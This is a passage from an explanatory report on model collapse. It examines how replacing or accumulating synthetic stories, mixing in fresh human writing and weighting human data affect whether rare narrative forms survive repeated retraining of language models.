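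Readers can also disagree because a story makes no sense, so they should answer a few questions about what happened and say whether they find the opposite judgment reasonable. Human readers are important because copies of one language model may agree for reasons unrelated to the story.

Researchers could also measure the share of stories with unresolved endings. They would need about 350 stories per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%. Classifier errors would increase that number. Llama's closure labels differed from the human ones in 22% of cases. If errors at that rate were equally likely in both directions, the measured fall would be 5.6 points instead of ten, and researchers would need about 1,200 stories per round. They should exclude stories that stop only because the model reached its length limit.

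Neither measure would reveal that every story in a collection poses the same difficult dilemma. To detect this, researchers could count distinct dilemmas, such as loyalty to a friend against honesty to a court, or compassion for one patient against fairness to the others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) offers a starting point with a dataset that includes 185 dilemmas extracted from four classic novels, 88 of them from *Les Misérables*. Any such count depends on how finely researchers divide dilemmas and how much text they read, so every round would need the same number of stories of similar length and the same grouping rules.

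A fair test would retrain a current model for perhaps five rounds, each time replacing the training data with the model's latest stories. It would use the same prompts in every round, several independent runs, and samples large enough to detect a meaningful decline. A control model would train on human stories in every round. If disagreement, unresolved endings and distinct dilemmas all stayed close to their levels in the first generated collection, the prediction of compounding loss would be wrong for that model and training method. A drop between the human stories and the first generated collection would not support the prediction, because mode collapse already predicts that drop. If the control declined just as much, the cause would be the training or sampling procedure, not the synthetic stories.

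## Does keeping the old stories prevent collapse?

Most of the forecasts so far assume replacement, in which each model learns only from the newest stories. Under accumulation, a developer instead keeps every story, including the original human ones, and adds each new batch to the pool. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that accumulation kept error from rising in language models trained on children's stories. The paper's mathematics explains why random errors stay small in a growing pool. Sharpening, unlike random error, pushes in the same direction every round, so accumulation slows the damage it does to rare forms but doesn't stop it.

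### Three ways to build the next training set

Suppose people write 12,000 stories and each model then writes 12,000 more. Under replacement, every model after the first trains on 12,000 synthetic stories. Under accumulation, the second model trains on 24,000 stories, half of them human, and the eleventh trains on 132,000, of which one in eleven is human. All the human stories stay in the pool, but their share of it shrinks towards zero as more models add to it.

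Accumulation increases the compute needed for training every round. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a version that keeps the whole pool but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. If each sample contained 12,000 stories, the eleventh model would be trained on about 1,090 human stories.

### The experiment on children's stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained four small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. One model used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had 9 million parameters. The other three used the design of Meta's Llama 2 and had 12, 42 and 125 million parameters.

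Each trained model wrote a new collection as large as TinyStories. The researchers then either replaced the previous training data with these stories or added them to it, and trained a new model from scratch on the result. They sampled most of the stories at a temperature of 1, and repeated the GPT-2 experiment at 0.3. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on held-out stories from TinyStories.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 10, replacement |
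|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacement raised the loss in every case, and raised it far more at the low temperature. A loss of 1.82 means that predicting the next token is about as hard as choosing among six equally likely tokens, while a loss of 9.85 is like choosing among 19,000. By round 8, the largest model was writing words like "possibilitant". Under accumulation, the loss fell slightly in every case, even at the low temperature, and the sample stories stayed readable.

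The models trained on accumulated data also saw more text, which could have explained their advantage. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version of replacement in which the synthetic collection grew each round to match the size of the accumulated pool. The GPT-2 model's loss still rose, to 2.18 by round 4, so keeping the original stories helped apart from the extra text. The extra text probably explains why the loss fell under accumulation instead of holding steady. When the researchers started with only a fifth of TinyStories, which gave the first model much less to learn from, the loss fell further, from 2.56 to 2.28.

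The pattern also held for a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, which got worse under replacement but kept about the same error over eight rounds of accumulation. Kazdan and colleagues later fine-tuned much larger language models, Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-and-response examples per round. The loss again rose under replacement but not under accumulation.

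### Why random errors stop growing

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with a much simpler learner, which fits a linear formula to noisy examples. The formula then labels the next batch of examples, with fresh noise, and the learner fits a new formula to them. Each fit adds a random error that averages zero. They measure the average squared distance between the latest formula and the true one.

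Under replacement, the second fit starts from the first formula, which contains the error e₁, and adds its own error e₂. After n rounds, the total error is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their squares add up, and the squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first. It equals σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs to the formula and T is the number of examples per round. Dohmatob and colleagues had proved this earlier.

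Under accumulation, the learner fits all n batches together, and the result is the average of what each batch would give separately. The first n − 1 batches average out to the previous formula. The newest batch gives the previous formula plus eₙ. Because it makes up only 1/n of the pool, the new formula equals the previous one plus eₙ/n. Squaring this gives an added error of 1/n² of the first round's. The total is therefore the first round's squared error multiplied by

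1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. Error builds up more when the collection grows but is entirely synthetic. If round n uses n times as many examples, all from the latest model, the squared error added in that round is 1/n of its usual size, but no older examples dilute it further. These errors add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which has no upper limit, although it grows only as fast as the logarithm of n.

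| Squared error, as a multiple of round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | none |
| Larger and larger synthetic sets | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Kazdan and colleagues proved a similar result for the bell curve that narrows to a point when each round's samples replace the previous ones. If each round instead adds n samples to the pool, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value. With 100 samples per round, the curve keeps 98.4% of its variance on average, no matter how many rounds follow.

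These results suggest that keeping the old stories limits drift, the random part of tail loss. In a pool that keeps everything, a form found in 12 of the original 12,000 stories cannot disappear by chance, because those 12 stories remain in every later round. However, the results assume that errors average to zero, and the errors caused by a low temperature or a post-trained model's tendency toward tidy endings do not.

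### Keeping everything but training on a sample

A fixed training budget weakens this protection. Kazdan and colleagues compared it with full accumulation and replacement in five settings, including language models trained on TinyStories. In all five, the error under a fixed budget was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. It usually levelled off under a fixed budget and usually kept rising under replacement. The evidence for levelling off is experimental. Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had proved it mathematically.

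For a rare form, the main advantage of keeping the old stories over replacing them is that a loss need not be permanent. If no model ever writes the form itself, a random sample of 12,000 stories from a pool of 132,000 includes about one of the 12 human examples on average, and has roughly a 32% chance of including none. A model trained on a sample with none would never see the form, but the next sample might contain it. Even then, one or two examples may not be enough for a model to learn a narrative form. A developer with a fixed training budget could avoid the problem by always including the rare human stories and sampling only the rest.

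### Are the fears unrealistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is a poor guide to the future of large language models. New synthetic text joins the human text already on the internet instead of replacing it, and developers train on ever larger amounts of both. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. Developers are also getting better at filtering out poor text. Kazdan and colleagues quote an investor who made the same point about culture, saying that *The Lord of the Rings* will stay in the training data.

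Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse would take a very long time. In the urn model, the expected number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Public human text amounts to roughly a quadrillion tokens, so they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. But this estimate considers only drift, and it measures the time until one item remains, whereas rare forms are lost much earlier.

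Schaeffer and colleagues are equally critical of some reassuring results. They point out that several proofs that models stay stable assume each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, and they know of no leading model trained that way.

Dohmatob and colleagues disagree. In their analysis, mixing human and synthetic data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes their finding that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether synthetic data leaves a model worse off than human data would, which can happen even when the error is limited. *ForTIFAI* (2025) takes a more practical approach. It reduces the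 human share from 100% to 15% over six stages and counts how many rounds of synthetic training a model gets through before its performance drops below a set threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues list some objections to their own position. Their conditions may be wrong or may not apply beyond the initial training of large models, and the benefits of caution might outweigh its drawbacks. The second objection matters most for fiction. A developer who commissions a new story collection can easily discard the old one, and if a newer model writes better prose, replacing its predecessor's stories would look like an improvement. So the assumption that old data is discarded, though unrealistic for the web, may be realistic for a planned collection.

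Schaeffer and colleagues worry that models may lose rare text even when data accumulates, though they don't estimate how much. When they wrote, they knew of no work connecting this loss to whether new data replaces the old data or is added to it. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote the position paper and both experimental papers on accumulation, so the strongest critics of the collapse narrative share this reservation.

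### What the TinyStories result leaves open

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the experiment's original data contains almost no human writing. The held-out stories used to calculate the loss come from the same source. The experiment therefore shows that accumulation preserved a model's ability to predict simple synthetic stories, and any forms that GPT-4 never wrote were missing from the start.

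The collection's variety is also partly artificial. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, found that the models produced a very repetitive set of stories even at a high temperature. They therefore required each story to use a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 simple words, and a random combination of features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. In one example, the words were "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and the story had to end badly. A girl decorates her room in an ancient house, and then a storm brings the roof down on her decorations.

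This method varied the stories' subjects more than their openings. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that 59% of the stories contain the phrase "Once upon a time". The collection has few of the features that concern critics of generated fiction, such as divided characters or strange forms. Researchers could still use it for a better test than anyone has run on it. Because only some prompts required a bad ending, they could count how many stories end badly in the original collection and in each later round.

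A bigger problem is that average loss can hardly detect a shrinking tail under accumulation. Suppose a model perfectly learns the distribution of a pool containing the original collection and ten synthetic batches of the same size. Because the original stories are one eleventh of the pool, the model gives each of them at least one eleventh of the probability that a perfect model of the original collection would. The loss on a whole story can then rise by at most ln 11, or about 2.4 nats, which is 0.012 per token for a story of 200 tokens.

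This limit holds no matter how narrow the synthetic stories are. If every model had stopped writing bad endings, the share of bad endings in the pool would have fallen to one eleventh of what it was, and the average loss would have risen by no more than 0.012. The GPT-2 model's loss fell by about 0.07 between rounds 1 and 4 of the experiment, which would have hidden a rise that small. The same reasoning explains why a temperature of 0.3 did so much harm under replacement and so little under accumulation. Replacement leaves nothing in the training data to keep the probability of unusual text from falling towards zero, and the loss rises steeply as that probability falls.

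### The faces without glasses

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they trained a network on photographs of celebrities' faces and had it generate about 163,000 new faces per round. Under replacement, it eventually drew only a single face. Under accumulation, it still drew both men and women, but its faces were less varied than those of a network trained only on photographs. It also seemed to stop drawing minor details such as glasses and accessories, though the researchers judged this from sample pictures and did not count them. Its error rose slowly, unlike in the language experiment.

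The network could still draw glasses. It compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from that code. When the researchers gave it real photographs of people with glasses or hats, it rebuilt them accurately. To generate a new face, it starts from a random code, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that few random codes now produce faces with glasses.

Stories might behave in the same way. A model trained on an accumulated pool might still write a good story in the form of committee minutes when asked for one, but almost never choose that form when simply asked for a story. Researchers would need to test the model with both kinds of prompt. If the developer's prompts leave the form open, the next batch will contain few stories written as minutes, even though the model could have written them.

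### A rare form in a growing pool

An illustrative calculation, not taken from a published study, shows how accumulation and systematic loss interact. Suppose that a rare form's retention factor s is 0.4 in every round, close to the first-round value in the earlier temperature example, and that every new batch is as large as the original human one.

Under replacement, the form's share is multiplied by 0.4 each round. After ten rounds, 0.01% of the original share is left.

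Under accumulation, the first model writes the form at 40% of its original rate. Half the pool is now human and half synthetic, so the form has 70% of its original share. The second model learns from this pool and writes the form at 0.4 × 70%, or 28%, of the original rate. The pool's share is then the average of 100%, 40% and 28%, which is 56%. In general, the nth synthetic batch multiplies the form's share of the pool by

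(n + s)/(n + 1)

After ten batches, 26% of the original share is left. The table gives the results for other values of s.

| Retention factor (s) | Replacement, 10 rounds | Accumulation, 10 batches | Accumulation, 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 81% | 66% |
| 0.64 | 1.2% | 46% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0.01% | 26% | 7% |
| 0 | 0% | 9% | 1% |

The value 0.64 matches the drop in morally ambivalent protagonists that Russell and colleagues found between human and AI stories. If every round repeated that drop, keeping the old stories would lower the share of stories in the pool with such protagonists from 59% to 27% after ten batches. Replacing the old stories with each new batch would lower it to less than 1%.

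The number of stories in the rare form goes up even as their share of the pool goes down. If the human collection has 12 of them and s is 0.4, the pool has about 35 among 132,000 stories after ten batches. Their share is then about 26% of the original, and the next model would write the form even less often, at 0.4 × 26%, or about 11%, of the original rate.

The share keeps falling because each new batch removes a fraction (1 − s)/(n + 1) of what is left. These fractions shrink in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum grows without limit. Random errors also enter the pool with a weight of about 1/n, but they partly cancel, so their combined size depends on the sum of 1/n², which is finite. Under accumulation, therefore, random errors level off while the effect of a constant bias keeps growing, though slowly. When s is 0.4, the pool must grow to about 3.2 times its size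 to halve the form's share.

The table of losses from the TinyStories experiment ends at round 4 for accumulation. By then, the form would still have 48% of its original share of the pool. An experiment of that length could easily miss a slow decline, even if its measure could detect this kind of loss.

Holding s constant is again too simple. In the 90/10 temperature example, the unusual form makes up 2.2% of the pool after ten batches of accumulation, but fixing s at its first-round value would give 2.7%. A real model could also keep more of the unusual form than the calculation suggests, because it may write a form it learned in earlier training.

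### Proofs that a constant bias wins

Two published results support this picture. One is from Kazdan and colleagues, who studied a method that estimates a distribution by blurring its data slightly. If every round uses the same amount of blurring, the error grows without limit even when all earlier data is kept, though very slowly. Each round multiplies the fine detail in the new batch by a constant below 1, and the equation for the pool has the same form as the one above, with that constant in place of s. The effects differ, however, because blurring spreads a distribution out and sharpening narrows it.

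They also found that blurring less as the pool grows remedies this. The equivalent for stories would be to bring s closer to 1 with each round, for example by raising a low sampling temperature towards 1. That would not correct a bias from the model's post-training.

The second result concerns a procedure closer to what a developer of story collections might use. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which a model generates more examples than it needs, and those nearest to some ideal are added to a pool that always retains the original data. For bell curves, the paper proves that the variance still falls to zero and the centre moves to the ideal. The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then very slowly, as does the rare form's share in the calculation above.

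In the same proof, the distance between the final distribution and the original one settles at a fixed value, even though no variety is left. Someone who checked only whether this distance kept growing would wrongly conclude that accumulation had prevented collapse. The theorem assumes a single ideal that never changes and data that follow a bell curve, which stories do not. But an editor or scoring model that always rates the same kind of story highest comes fairly close to meeting the first assumption.

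Larger batches would not solve the problem, because a bigger pool of stories only gives a more precise estimate of a share that is already too low. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different task, choosing which variables to give a statistical model. Accumulation can keep the right variables in use if the pooled data still rank them above the wrong ones, but if the ranking has reversed, more data only make the wrong answer more certain.

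### How much to add, and who writes it

Keeping the old stories helps much less if the batches grow with the pool. If every model writes as many stories as the pool already holds, the pool doubles each round and human stories quickly become a tiny part of it. With s at 0.4, the form's share is multiplied by 0.7 each round, which leaves 2.8% of it after ten rounds, compared with 26% when the batches stay the same size. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss a possible real case, an image experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. Collapse seemed to occur only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the pool already contained. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some of the proofs in favour of accumulation assume that the output of synthetic data does not grow too fast. Synthetic stories are cheap to produce, so a developer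 could exceed such a limit unintentionally.

Another option is to keep the old model as well as the old stories. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* treats a model that never retrains as a stable source of data, like human writing. In its theory, errors stay under control if every model learns, directly or through other models, from stable sources alone or from a network that remains connected to them. The theory covers statistical error, not a preference for typical stories, but the calculation for a rare form leads to a similar result. If the first model writes all ten batches, each contains the form at 40% of its original rate. The whole pool then contains it at 45% of that rate, and further batches from the same model can never push it below 40%. However, the developer gives up any improvement in the writing that a newer model would bring.

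## How much new human writing is enough?

Keeping old stories slows the loss of rare forms, and a developer can also add new human writing in every round. Published estimates of how much human text a training loop needs range from a single example per round to more than 99% of the data. Xie and Hu conclude that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task. It also depends on the goal. A very small amount of human text can stop a model from ending up with only one kind of output, but keeping a rare form near its original share can require most of the data to be human-written.

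### One human example per round

The smallest estimate comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. In each round, the current model generates M examples and the researchers fit the next model to them. Chance shifts the fitted averages from round to round until every example is alike, as in the urn. Adding one example from outside the loop in each round can prevent this, however large M is.

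One outside example among a million makes no practical difference in ordinary statistics, but it matters in repeated training because a larger sample size M also weakens drift. The outside example's influence and the variance that chance adds in each round are both proportional to 1/M, so their ratio doesn't depend on M.

Roudi's university, King's College London, claimed in a press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), that one outside data point prevents models from collapsing into "gibberish" in all cases. The paper is about lost variety, not gibberish. Jangjoo and colleagues write more cautiously that the benefit depends on the model and the outside data, and that large neural networks operate in a very different regime.

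They also derive how much a model still drifts when it receives outside examples. If a form's true share is p and each round includes m human stories, their formula implies that the form's share varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/(2m + 1). If p is one in 1,000 and m is 1, the form is missing from a collection of 12,000 stories about 98% of the time. The one human story has the form only once in 1,000 rounds, on average, and drift usually removes it soon afterwards. One human story per round therefore preserves some variety but doesn't protect any particular rare form. Even with 500 human stories per round, the typical swing in the form's share is as large as the share itself.

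### How thin the human share can become

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) ask when a training loop recovers the true distribution, which is a harder question. They assume that a developer keeps all old data, adds a new batch each round, and cannot tell which examples are human. They also assume that the data follow a bell curve in one or more dimensions.

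Whether the model converges on the truth depends on the human share of each new batch and that batch's share of the whole pool. The model converges if and only if the product of these two shares, added up over all rounds, grows without limit. With batches of equal size, the new batch's share of the pool falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the round number. A constant human share h then gives a sum of about h × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no upper limit, so any constant share above zero is enough, even 1%.

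The human share can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. A share that falls as 1/ln t, where t is the training round, is enough, but one that falls as 1/√t falls too fast. At round 10,000, these shares would be about 11% and 1%.

Convergence can be extremely slow, however. Turgeman and Tirer prove that human text must make up more than half of each batch for the error to fall as fast as it would with human data alone. Below half, their formula gives the following amounts of data for halving the squared error:

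| Human share of each batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 5% | about 1,000 times |
| 1% | about 10¹⁵ times |

With a 10% human share, a pool of 12,000 stories would have to grow to about 384,000. The error can also rise before it falls. When Turgeman and Tirer started with 20 examples and added ten per round, the error first rose by 25% with a 10% human share and by 62% with a 1% share. A developer who runs only five or ten rounds might stop before the error starts to fall.

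They also retrained an image generator on small pictures. Its quality rose above its starting level whenever the batches included real pictures, but when the share of real pictures was low, it eventually stopped improving. The theory doesn't predict that it would stop.

These guarantees require synthetic data that is faithful on average. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied a pool that gains synthetic data but no new human data. They too proved that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model can avoid collapse as the human share approaches zero. They also proved that collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly without some of those assumptions. Neither guarantee applies to a model that writes at a low temperature or produces tidy endings too often, because its output isn't faithful on average.

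### Whether the human text has to be new

Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops for image generators. One used only synthetic pictures, the second added synthetic pictures to a fixed set of real ones, and the third brought in new real pictures each round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the loop with new real pictures avoided degradation. In that loop, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the final model, but performance declined once the amount passed a threshold.

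Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), however, proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that a loop can be stable with a fixed set of real data if the first model is good enough and the real data make up a large enough share. Even with a nearly perfect first model, the proof requires fewer than half as many synthetic examples as real ones, and a worse model lowers that limit. A developer with 12,000 human stories and a nearly perfect first model could therefore add fewer than 6,000 synthetic ones, so more than two thirds of the collection would be human.

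In this theory, each round of training brings the model closer to the best fit its design allows. With a nearly perfect first model and one synthetic example for every four real ones, each round removes at least two thirds of the remaining gap. A two-thirds human share is sufficient for stability, but Bertrand and colleagues did not show that it is necessary. In their image experiments, one type of model stayed stable on small pictures of objects even with equal numbers of real and synthetic examples. On pictures of faces, it was stable only with fewer than one synthetic example for every two real ones. Each model also continued training from its predecessor, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrepresentative of how leading models are trained.

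The disagreement is largely about what counts as success. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes a loop that levels off below the first model's performance from one that doesn't decline at all. The paper credits fixed real data with the former, and new real data or an outside check on the synthetic data with the latter. (It also proposes a training method intended to prevent the decline without new data.)

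He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, explain why reusing a fixed set of real data can only help so much. All the synthetic data derives from that one set, so it cannot contain more information about the world than the set did. Suppose a developer has 1,200 human stories, none of them written as committee minutes. Reusing them for ten rounds will never supply that form. If one in 1,000 human stories takes that form, the chance that ten new batches of 1,200 would all miss it is about six in a million.

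### Variety and closeness need different amounts

Seddik and colleagues studied a training loop that reuses the same N human examples and adds n examples from the latest model. They found that the chance that two examples differ stays close to its original value even when n is much larger than N. But they concluded that for the model to stay close to the first one, the amount of synthetic data must be exponentially smaller than the amount of human data.

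The second conclusion is much too strict as practical advice. With a vocabulary of 600 tokens and a million human examples of what follows one context, the guarantee that Seddik and colleagues prove covers only about five synthetic examples if the distance from the first model must stay below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The training loop can include far more synthetic data than the exponential requirement allows without drifting far from the first model, because that requirement comes from the method of proof. Each later model in the paper's setup is a weighted average of the first model, with weight N/(N + n), and the newest synthetic sample, with weight n/(N + n). Its distance from the first model therefore can't exceed 2n/(N + n), which stays below 0.1 for up to about 52,000 synthetic examples. The paper's experiment with a small model trained on Shakespeare fits this milder view, since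 mixing in the original text kept the model's distance from the first one stable over the rounds.

### Giving human text more weight

A developer who knows which stories are human can make each one count for more during training. He and colleagues worked out the best weight for a loop in which new human data arrives each round and old data is no longer available, perhaps because of privacy rules. If k is the number of human examples per synthetic one, the best weight for the human data as a whole is

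(√(k² + 4k) − k)/2

With equal amounts, this is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The table applies their formulas to other mixtures. Each error is a multiple of the squared error from training on the round's new human data alone.

| Human share of examples | Best weight for human data | Error with the best weight | Error with simple mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
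| 10% | 28% | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Synthetic data helps here because it contains information from earlier human data that the developer has since discarded. It helps most when each round adds little new human data, which is also when ignoring which examples are human does the most harm.

He et al. also found the lowest weight on human data that keeps the error in the estimated spread of the data from becoming infinite. With 12,000 synthetic examples, it is about one part in 12,000, the weight of a single example. This agrees well with the result of Jangjoo et al. and is far below the best weight. The weights again assume that the synthetic data has no systematic bias. If the previous model produces too little of a form, the human stories should get more weight than the formula gives them.

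### When 1% synthetic text is too much

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse, meaning that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model. The proof is for regression, the task of predicting a number from other numbers.

Estimating an average is a simplified example of why this happens. Suppose that human data has a standard deviation of 1 and that the average of synthetic data is off by 1. The average of a mixture with 1% synthetic data is off by 0.01, however large the mixture is. The random error with T examples is 1/√T, which falls to 0.01 at 10,000 examples. Beyond that, the constant error is larger than the random error, so adding more of the same mixture helps little.

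An error of 0.01 could be harmless in practice. Dohmatob and colleagues studied whether a developer can keep improving a model by adding data, which is a much stricter standard than keeping it usable. If 1% of the training stories were synthetic and never used a rare form, that form's share would fall by only 1% of its original value. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models can make the problem worse, although their theory suggests that models large enough to fit all the training data exactly may reduce it.

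*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) offers evidence against extending this result to large language models. It notes that the language test in *Strong Model Collapse* used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the BabyStories collection. In its own larger experiments, which covered one round, mixing human text with synthetic rephrasings of existing text did not degrade performance at the scales tested. But textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of human text.

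A rephrased text keeps much of what its human author chose to say. A synthetic story written from a short prompt has no human original, so it is probably closer to the textbook case of model collapse. However, the experiment measured general performance, and it covered only one round of training, so it cannot show what builds up over several.

### How much of a rare form survives

None of these results gives the share of training stories that humans must write to preserve a rare narrative form that models consistently under-produce. An illustrative calculation, not taken from a published study, gives a rough answer.

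Let a be the share of fresh human stories in each round's training collection, p the form's share of human writing, and s the retention factor. The rest of the collection comes from the latest model. If the form had a share of x in that model's training collection, the model writes it at a rate of s × x. The next collection therefore contains the form at a rate of

ap + (1 − a)sx

The share stops changing when this equals x, which happens at

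x = ap/(1 − (1 − a)s)

The table gives this final level as a percentage of the form's share of human writing.

| Fresh human share | s = 0.9 | s = 0.64 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 53% | 24% | 16% |
| 25% | 77% | 48% | 36% |
| 50% | 91% | 74% | 62% |
| 75% | 97% | 89% | 83% |

To keep the form at 90% of its full share, human stories must make up about 47% of the training data if s is 0.9, 76% if s is 0.64, and 84% if s is 0.4. If s is 1, any amount of human writing returns the form to its full share. This is the main reason a trace of human data is enough in theories of unbiased models. In those theories, human stories only have to correct for chance, but here they must also replace what the model leaves out in every round.

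The form declines quickly. With a at 10% and s at 0.4, it has 46% of its original share after one round, 27% after two and 20% after three, close to its final 16%. It is even rarer in the model's own stories, because the model writes it at only 0.4 times the rate in its training collection.

Keeping all the old stories delays this decline but doesn't change the final level. If every batch added to a growing pool is 10% human, the form's share of the pool after ten batches is 36% of its original level, compared with 26% if the batches are entirely synthetic. After many more batches, the figure for the 10% human pool also approaches 16%.

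Giving human stories extra weight in training helps more. When they make up 10% of the data, the formula from He and colleagues gives them 28% of the weight, which would raise the final level from 16% to about 40%.

Assuming a constant s is again optimistic when the bias comes from temperature. In the earlier example of a form with a 10% share and a temperature of 0.7, using 10% fresh human writing leaves the form at about 1.2% of the collection. That is 12% of its original share, whereas a constant s of 0.42 would predict that it keeps 16%.

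### Choosing the human stories

The formula gives averages, but in a real collection the number of stories with a given form is a whole number, which can be zero. A collection of 12,000 stories that is 10% human has 1,200 human stories. A form found in one human story in 1,000 appears in 1.2 of them on average, but about 30% of the time it appears in none. A collection can therefore meet its percentage target and still have no human-written example of the form the target was meant to protect.

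A developer can do much better by choosing rare stories on purpose. To keep the form at one story in 1,000, the whole collection needs 12 examples. With s at 0.4, the model's 10,800 stories would include about four, so the 1,200 human stories need to include about eight. Without deliberate choice, the collection would hold the form at only 90% of its share even if 84% of the stories, more than 10,000, were human.

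At eight stories per form, 1,200 human stories could cover 150 forms of this rarity if each story counted towards only one. But an editor cannot set a quota for a form that nobody has recognised, so it would be sensible to fill part of the human share at random. Deliberate choice could also introduce a bias, for example if the editor always picked funny examples of stories written as committee minutes.

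With only eight examples, a model may also learn those particular stories instead of the form. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that image models retrained on their own pictures gradually stopped producing new images and copied their training data. Copying began later with larger collections, but a model that started with only 1,024 pictures copied from the first round. The numbers don't transfer to fiction, because these were image models trained under replacement, but the risk is a reason to find eight different stories for each round.

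### How much new writing is still human

A developer who collects new text from the web can't be sure that people wrote it. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, reports an August 2026 Pew finding that over a third of the web pages that have appeared since ChatGPT came out show signs of AI authorship. That figure is an average over almost four years, so the share among the newest pages may well be higher, but a page with signs of AI authorship could still be mostly written by a person.

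If exactly a third of new text were machine-written, a would be about 67%. A form with an s of 0.4 would then settle at 77% of its share in human writing, and one with an s of 0.64 would settle at 85%. These figures are based on the assumption that a single biased model wrote all the machine-written text, but the web mixes text from many models and many people's prompts.

The best figures for fiction are still those of Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose software found AI-written text in about 37% of self-published genre novels. About 76% of the text would be human even if the more heavily affected books, 20% of the total, were entirely machine-written and the other affected books were a quarter machine-written. This assumes that the books are equally long and the software is right. By the toy formula, a human share of about 76% is enough to keep 90% of a form's frequency when s is 0.64. Text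 collected at random from this market would therefore still preserve such a form fairly well, but it would eventually stop doing so if the machine-written share kept growing.

Estimates of this kind depend on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 35% of pages as machine-written. If it catches 80% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share of machine-written pages is 40%. If it catches 90% but wrongly flags 15%, the true share is about 27%. If the error rates are known, an estimate for a whole market can be corrected this way, but the correction doesn't show which individual stories are human.

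Turgeman and Tirer regard reliable detection of machine-written text as an open problem. They calculate that if detection were perfect, training on only the human examples would be as good as having about 1,000 times as much information, given a million accumulated examples and a human share of 5% to 10% in each batch. The weights proposed by He and colleagues require a developer to know which examples are human, and for this they point to detectors and to watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks that a model leaves in its text. A watermark helps only if the model's developer has added one. Detectors can fail badly on fiction, and they almost never identified text from the models fine-tuned on a single author's work as AI-written.

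Publication dates are more dependable evidence of human authorship. Fiction published before the first capable language models is almost certainly human-written, but it contains only the forms and subjects writers had used by then. For newer work, a developer could commission stories or license them from writers who can show their drafts. Even those stories may be only partly human, because a writer may have taken ideas from a model, as some did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

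## Can selection or diversity training stand in for human writing?

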